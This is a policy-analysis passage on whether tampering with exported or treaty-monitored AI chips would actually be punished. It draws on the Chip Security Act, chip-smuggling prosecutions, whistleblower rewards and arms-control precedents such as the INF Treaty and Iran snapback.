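In the basic formula, raising the chance of detection deters slightly more than raising the penalty by the same proportion. With a gain of 10, a loss of 90 and an 8 percent chance of detection, cheating is worth 2 to the operator. Raising the chance of detection by a quarter, to 10 percent, reduces that to zero. Raising the loss by a quarter reduces it only to 0.2, because only a higher chance of detection also makes the operator more likely to forfeit the gain. The difference is larger for a leader who accepts big risks. If a loss of 180 seems to such a leader only one and a half times as bad as a loss of 90, doubling the penalty adds less deterrence than doubling the chance of detection.

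Studies of ordinary crime generally find that the likelihood of being caught deters more than the size of the punishment. That agrees with the formula, but the behavior of burglars and drivers is a poor guide to that of governments. Some research tests the inspection game itself, including several studies by Rauhut that Ishikawa and Fontanari cite. One of these, written with Winter, is called "How More Severe Punishment Generates Less Norm Enforcement". Its title describes the verifier's half of the paradox, in which heavier penalties lead to fewer inspections.

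Arms control offers little evidence for comparing the two, because so few states have been caught cheating. *Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter of Avenhaus and Canty's book *Compliance Quantified*, observes that inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases. Some may comply because they fear detection and others because they never wanted to cheat, but the inspection record doesn't show which.

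The secret nuclear facilities that the IAEA's older system missed are a little more informative. They suggest that states considered where they were likely to be caught, though they may have had other reasons for secrecy. They also suggest that frequent inspections of declared data centers could move some cheating to hidden ones instead of stopping it.

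## Whether detected tampering would bring consequences

Inspections do little to deter an operator if nothing happens after inspectors report tampering. Governments or courts must believe the finding, identify who is responsible, and decide to act, and the penalty must outweigh what the operator gained. Suppose they believe 90 percent of findings, identify who is responsible in 80 percent of those cases, and act in half of the cases that remain. Only 36 percent of findings would then lead to a penalty. In the earlier example, this would raise the chance of detection needed for deterrence from 10 percent to about 24 percent.

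The obstacles to punishing tampering differ between export controls and an international agreement. American prosecutors enforcing export controls have courts, subpoenas and long practice in proving who shipped what, but the culprit may be a shell company in another country. Under an international agreement, everyone knows which state controls a declared data center, but no court can fine that state.

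### A duty to report tampering

The Chip Security Act, which provides for companies to report tampering with exported AI chips, would be a first step towards consequences under export controls. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, while Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* reported a 42–0 vote.

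Under the committee's text, which Rehman quotes, the Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on every advanced AI chip sent abroad. The mechanism would have to show whether anyone has diverted the chip to a country of concern. Commerce would also have to write a rule requiring that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) be notified of any chip whose mechanism fails to show this. The notification requirement would cover evidence of tampering or attempted tampering, including efforts to "disable, spoof, falsify" or get around the mechanism.

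Companies would have to report a chip they can't vouch for, even without proof that anyone had altered it. They would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the on-chip mechanism, which should keep many ordinary faults from becoming government cases.

On-site audits are optional. The bill lists "periodic" audits or inventories as one kind of mechanism, alongside timed location checks, attestations by a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, and anything else Commerce finds convincing. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that periodic audits might be announced in advance, so an operator could move the evidence before the auditors arrive. The objection seems sound, although nothing in the quoted definition rules out random visits if Commerce wants to require them.

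In June, the bill's sponsor, Congressman Bill Huizenga, offered a revised version as an amendment to the defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The committee's text says that the final rule "includes" a duty to report tampering, but Huizenga's says that it "may include" one, so Commerce could write a rule without it.

The deadlines are long, as the table shows for Huizenga's version.

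| Step | Deadline after enactment | Date if the bill became law on 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on suitable mechanisms | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Proposed rules | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Final rules, and mechanisms required on exports | 1 year | December 2027 |
| First study of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Requirement for stronger mechanisms, if Commerce wants one | 4 years | December 2030 |

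The original bill of May 2025 allowed only 180 days for the first mechanisms and the reporting duty. Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines, but notes that they are maximums, so Commerce could move faster. The requirement also appears to apply only when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip. A chip already in a foreign data center would not be covered if it stays there.

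Huizenga's text also lacks a separate ban on tampering, so Commerce would have to add one through its rules or licence conditions. It leaves Commerce to clarify who must report. It also says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, or any mechanism that might hinder how a chip works, so a chip reported as altered could keep running while officials decide what to do.

The study of stronger mechanisms may be the most useful part of the bill for judging whether detection can work. Commerce would have to estimate the cost of tampering with chips "at-scale", which Ansari's argument about laboratory attacks does not include. But the first estimate would not be due until two years after enactment.

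### Industry objections and the defence bill

Chipmakers say they support the export rules but dispute how to enforce them. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2026) warned that rushing unproven security features into law could undermine global trust in American chips. In a joint letter, industry associations including CCIA, CTA, CTIA, the Cybersecurity Coalition, SIA and TechNet urged lawmakers to evaluate the proposed approaches with experts at NIST, the American standards agency, before requiring any of them.

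A former congressman makes the commercial argument in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted for a defence bill that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites free of American parts. The column predicts a similar shift for chips and cites Huawei's shipments in China, which rose to 572,000 AI accelerators in the first half of 2026 from more than 300,000 a year earlier. These shipments are weak evidence about the effect of a tracking rule, because the United States had already barred its best chips from China, which gave Chinese buyers a much stronger reason to switch. The satellite precedent would apply better to customers in places such as Malaysia or the Gulf, who can still choose between American and Chinese chips.

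Congressman Bill Foster's account of NVIDIA's private view weakens the objection that tracking is infeasible, though he says the company never put that view in writing, according to Newsroom America. The Center for AI Safety calls further study a delaying tactic. Neither point is evidence that the checks would withstand tampering, so it is still reasonable for the industry to want testing, whatever its motives.

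Huizenga's version would let Commerce waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if existing export powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips. Commerce would have to send Congress a quantitative justification 30 days before issuing a waiver.

By November 2026 the Senate's version of the annual defence bill contained the act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Trump administration had not endorsed it. Eastland, citing unnamed sources, reported that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the act in the final package, and that the bill had undergone minimal changes. Congress has passed a defence package every year for half a century, but at that point congressional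 leaders had not released the text and Congress had not voted, so it was still uncertain whether reporting tampering would be compulsory.

### What smuggling cases show

Smuggling cases show what the American government does once it learns that chips are not where they should be. It would probably use the same investigators, courts and sanctions against an exporter or buyer who tampered with chips. But smuggling need not involve tampering, so these cases provide little evidence about whether inspectors would recognise an altered chip.

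The government learns of only part of the smuggling. An estimated 450,000-plus chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, which Tavenner compares to the contents of one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, cites an estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. Together, the two figures would mean that smuggling more than doubled in 2025, but they may come from different methods. Indictments and press investigations have exposed over ten schemes, and total smuggling could be two or ten times the known amount, depending on whether those schemes account for half of it or a tenth.

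Prosecutors have brought cases of very different sizes. In November 2025 the Justice Department charged a group accused of sending chips to China through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. In March 2026 it charged the three men in the Super Micro case, which allegedly involved billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to a congressional release carried by Asianet Newsable. Neither accusation had yet been tested in court.

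In one case that did end in a conviction, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty in October 2025. He and his company had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. The plea came quickly, five months after the last shipment, and investigators in the wider case seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. But $160 million is only 2 to 3 percent of the value of the chips that smugglers supposedly moved in 2024. The Justice Department announced the plea on 8 December 2025, the same day President Trump said that NVIDIA could sell H200s to approved customers in China.

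The case of Megaspeed, a data-center company in Singapore, went more slowly. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Commerce agents spent months investigating the company for suspected smuggling. NVIDIA, which counted Megaspeed among its major customers, then had its lawyers contact the agents, and the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. On 23 November 2026, Commerce put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which bars American firms from supplying a company without a licence. This was about a year after the Justice Department received the case, but less than four weeks after the New York Times reported on links between NVIDIA's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The timing suggests that publicity contributed more to the penalty than the investigation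 did, although outsiders can't tell how strong the evidence was in 2025.

BIS also has a small staff for this work, with fewer than 600 people in the mid-2020s. It reported about 1,500 checks on foreign buyers in 2023, covering every kind of controlled export from machine tools to chips. Shavit's sampling method, applied to the world's chips at the end of 2026, would need about 386 inspectors for AI hardware alone. Besides checking buyers, BIS finds diversion through trade and licence records, intelligence, industry tips, and self-reports by companies. Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that the aim is broadly to break up large smuggling rings, since stopping every shipment would be impossible.

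### Paying people to report violations

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would encourage insiders to come forward. People whose original information leads to successful enforcement could receive 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. BIS would have to set up a secure website for tips within 120 days of enactment and open an investigation into any credible report within 60 days. It would update the informant every 30 days, and employers could not dismiss or harass staff for reporting lawfully. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has also passed the bill, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation*, but it needed full House approval to go to the president.

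An insider can reveal who ordered the tampering and why, information that a broken seal doesn't provide. That would help with attribution, which is otherwise difficult when a chip has passed through several resellers. Insiders' tips could also expose a class break that leaves no physical trace.

The size of the reward depends on whether the violator can pay. Civil fines for export violations can reach twice the value of the transaction. The 2,400 chips that the smuggler sent on from Malaysia would be worth about $132 million at the earlier estimate of $55,000 each, so the fine could be $264 million and the reward $26 million to $79 million. But if the only culprit is a shell company with no assets, the government collects nothing, and the informant might get nothing either. The bill therefore gives people more reason to report a large server manufacturer than a small smuggling ring.

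### How much a company stands to lose

Export penalties can severely damage a violator that depends on American parts. In 2017 the Chinese telecoms company ZTE admitted illegally sending American equipment to Iran. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the staff involved, and banned Americans from supplying it for seven years. Within a month ZTE said it had stopped its main operations.

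President Trump then announced that he wanted ZTE back in business. Commerce lifted the ban in July, after ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow, which the government could take if the company broke the rules again. Such a ban can therefore hurt a company within weeks, but political leaders can lift it almost as quickly.

An operator that rents out NVIDIA chips depends just as much on its supplier. The Commerce Department can act against it without asking any other government, and the United States loses little if one reseller goes out of business. For ordinary companies with a business to protect, the threat of such action seems credible once officials have decided who is responsible for the tampering.

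The threat of punishment is weaker when the government wants the trade. Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, according to licensing records described by Lau and colleagues. That is almost twice the number estimated to have been smuggled over two years. None of the approved chips had shipped by then, and NVIDIA later halted its H200 shipments. Licensed sales are legal, unlike smuggling, but a buyer who expects the rules to loosen next year has less to fear from breaking them now. Companies can also influence the rules. According to Eastland, NVIDIA led a lobbying effort, backed by the White House, that removed an earlier chip bill from the 2025 defence package.

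### When states broke arms agreements

Arms-control agreements offer the best evidence on what happens when the violator is a state. The delays in the table run from when inspectors, exiles or a rival government revealed the violation.

| Violator | Finding | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | June 1991: inspectors see hidden equipment for enriching uranium | August 1991: the UN Security Council condemns Iraq and demands full access | 7 weeks |
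| North Korea | April 1993: the IAEA's board finds a breach of its safeguards agreement | October 1994: North Korea agrees to freeze plutonium production | Nearly 19 months |
| North Korea | February 2003: the board refers the country to the Security Council again | October 2006: UN sanctions, five days after a nuclear test | 3 years 8 months |
| Iran | August 2002: an exiled opposition group reveals secret nuclear sites | December 2006: first UN sanctions | 4 years 4 months |
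| Russia | July 2014: the United States publicly alleges a breach of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | August 2019: the United States leaves the treaty | 5 years |

Iraq is the exception because it had just lost the Gulf War, sanctions were already in force, and a resolution from April 1991 obliged it to give up its weapons programmes and admit inspectors. When Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots that June to keep inspectors away from a convoy of enrichment equipment, the Security Council could respond without negotiating new powers. Few states would sign a chip agreement on the terms Iraq accepted after its defeat.

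Other countries had good evidence that North Korea had violated its obligations, but no good way to respond. IAEA laboratories found that its plutonium samples didn't match its declaration, a discrepancy similar to one a false chip log would create. North Korea refused a special inspection of two suspected waste sites and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Military action was risky because North Korea could shell Seoul, and China opposed sanctions. The 1994 settlement offered North Korea fuel oil and two reactors in return for freezing its plutonium program, so detection brought it a reward as well as restrictions. North Korea left the treaty in 2003, and the Security Council imposed no sanctions until after it had tested a bomb.

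The delay over Iran was partly deliberate. European governments held off referring Iran to the UN Security Council while they negotiated, and Iran suspended enrichment for much of that time. A slow response is therefore not always a failure. In a chip agreement, a similar delay would help only if inspectors could confirm that the suspect chips were switched off.

The INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, shows how hard it can be to convince other states that a violation has occurred. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the American case against a new Russian cruise missile relied on intelligence that Washington would not fully disclose. Russia denied the violation, and NATO's members didn't jointly endorse the charge until December 2018. The following month, Russia displayed a missile canister and said the missile's range was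 only 480 kilometres. American officials stayed away because seeing the canister would not establish the missile's range. A state accused of tampering with AI chips could likewise show diplomats an intact chip without disproving the charge.

Governments have also acted on a mistaken belief. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Compliance may therefore not protect an operator from a rival that has already decided to act.

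In a more recent case, the IAEA's board declared on 12 June 2025 that Iran was breaching its safeguards obligations, and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites the next day. Israel must have planned the attack well before the finding, so the finding almost certainly did not cause it. In July Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which left inspectors knowing less than before.

All of these delays are longer than the 14 days that the earlier timing examples allowed for a response. With Iraq's seven weeks instead, and the same weekly inspections and week of analysis, the response would come 62 or 63 days after the violation started. An operator altering chips by hand on 50 benches would not have finished by then, but one with 500 benches or a firmware attack would have. With the delay in any other row, every violation in those examples would be finished before the response came.

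A chip agreement would achieve little without the United States and China, but unlike North Korea, Iran and Iraq, each can veto any Security Council resolution against itself. The responses below therefore have to work without the Council.

### Cutting off chips and licences

The most direct response to detected tampering would be to stop selling the violator new chips. This threat is credible because so few companies design and make them, and because existing chips quickly become outdated. If the world's stock of computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, a country that holds a tenth of it and receives no new chips will hold 4 percent after one year and 1.6 percent after two.

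Cutting off chip supplies works too slowly to stop a violation already under way. In one month the world's stock of chips would grow by only about 8 percent, while the violator could complete a large training run on the chips it already has. The response also depends on the violator. The United States can't lose access to chip designs its own companies own, though Taiwan could in principle withhold fabrication and the Netherlands could withhold chipmaking machines. China is building up its own supply, as Huawei's shipments show, and every threat of a cut-off gives it another reason to do so.

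If the chips needed licences to run, the verifier could also let those lapse. Newsroom America reports that Foster has said he plans a stricter bill in the new year, which would require advanced GPUs to have a verified licence before they can connect. But a state that has defeated the logs on its chips may have defeated the licence check too, in which case letting the licences lapse would stop only the chips it hadn't tampered with.

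### Closer inspection

A milder response is to demand more access, which Baker and colleagues propose for ambiguous findings. This puts little burden on the verifier and does limited harm to an innocent operator, so governments should be willing to do it. The access could also produce evidence that makes other governments more willing to act.

An inspection is a penalty only if the operator has something to hide, and such an operator can refuse it. North Korea did so in 1993, when the IAEA asked for a special inspection. Its refusal helped convince other governments that the accusation was true. For a refusal to have more effect under a chip agreement, the text would have to say in advance that refusing an inspection counts as a violation.

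### Resuming development

If two countries have paused the development of more capable AI and one cheats, the other may also stop complying and restart its own programme, as the leader does in Gan's model. The threat is believable because the injured country needs nobody's permission and would be acting in its own interest. The United States left the INF Treaty on 2 August 2019 and 16 days later tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty had banned. It had begun preparatory research, which the treaty allowed, in 2017.

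The American withdrawal from the treaty probably did not hurt Russia, which kept its missile and no longer had to deny having it. American officials had complained that the treaty left China free to build such missiles, so Russia's violation was not their only reason to leave. A country that regretted pausing its AI work might similarly welcome a finding of tampering, true or false, as an excuse to resume it.

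Threatening to resume unrestrained AI development is a poor deterrent if both sides signed the agreement because they thought such development endangered everyone, since carrying out the threat would also endanger the side that made it. A government might tolerate a small violation to avoid that danger, and an operator that expected this could keep its tampering small. A proportionate threat might be more believable. For every 10,000 chips that one side can't account for, the other could withdraw 10,000 of its own from inspection until the dispute is settled. No government is known to have proposed this for chips, and it would leave more hardware unmonitored.

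### Penalties agreed in advance

Most of the delays in the table arose because governments had to agree on a response after the finding. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran instead required agreement to prevent a response, under a procedure called *snapback*. If a participant complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Because a veto could only block that vote, no permanent member could use one to protect Iran.

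Iran first exceeded the nuclear deal's enrichment limits in July 2019, a year after the United States left the deal. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later as designed, although Russia and China disputed the legality of this. Snapback had shortened the Security Council's part of the process from years to 30 days, but the three governments took six years to decide to use it.

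A chip agreement could remove some of that discretion as well. It might specify that certain findings, such as proof that a chip's key was copied or that an inspector was turned away, automatically trigger the first penalty. Each side could place money in escrow, as ZTE did, and lose part of it automatically. This could also protect honest operators, who would know the worst penalty a given finding could bring. However, a rule strict enough to work quickly will sometimes mistake a hardware fault for tampering and punish it, and a government that foresees this may insist on exceptions that bring the delay back.

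Even snapback takes 30 days, longer than the 29-day training run in the earlier example, so the agreement would still need a way to switch off suspect racks immediately. At $5,000 a day per idle rack, the figure used earlier, shutting down a hall of 1,000 chips would cost about $70,000 a day, and a site of 100,000 chips about $7 million a day. The parties could agree that the verifier repays that money if the operator is found innocent. This would make the operator more willing to accept a shutdown and the verifier more reluctant to order one on weak evidence.
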